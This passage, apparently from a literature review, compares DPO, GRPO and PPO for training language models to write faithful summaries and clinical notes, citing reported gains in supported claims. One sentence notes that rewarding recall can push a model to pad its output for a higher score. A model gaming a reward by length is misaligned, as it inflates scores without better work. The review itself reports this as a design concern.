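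Pham and colleagues address this by rewarding each sentence separately. A sentence gets no reward if the model copied it, if it adds no information beyond the question, or if the passages do not support it. They trained four models this way with GRPO and tested them on five datasets. In the median case, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. A similar score could rank pairs for DPO, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

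### Comparisons on summaries

Song and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, an older online algorithm, on summaries. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same scores they had used to rank the DPO pairs. PPO lowered faithfulness from the untrained model's 86.4 to 84.2, while DPO raised it to 93.1. They attribute PPO's drop to the reward model, which had trouble combining three kinds of quality into one accurate score.

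Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write clinical notes using GRPO, without a separate reward model. The reward was each note's F1 against a list of facts that GPT-4o had extracted from the doctor-patient conversation. On conversations from a dataset not used in training, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and recall from 65.2% to 69.7%. When GPT-5 compared the notes, it chose the trained model's more often for completeness, but the two models were almost level on factuality. The study has no DPO baseline.

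Rewarding recall can lead to longer summaries, since a model can cover more facts by writing more. *SUMONE* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a model to condense an AI agent's history, subtracts a length penalty from the reward for this reason.

Two comparisons from 2026 found opposite results for DPO, but neither tested faithful summarisation. *GVPO++* (2026) compares DPO with a method that learns from groups of scored summaries. On Reddit posts, human judges preferred DPO's summaries 34% of the time. The reward measured general quality, and both methods trained only on summaries from the reference model, so neither learned online.

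*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about passages that contradict common knowledge. A 3-billion-parameter model followed the passage 62.2% of the time before training, 62.0% after GRPO and 67.3% after DPO. The result comes from a single training run per method, and choosing an answer is much easier than writing a summary.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning after DPO, as they did for the open models Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, the faithfulness gap between accepted and rejected claims widened during DPO, and the final reinforcement learning stage did little to narrow it.
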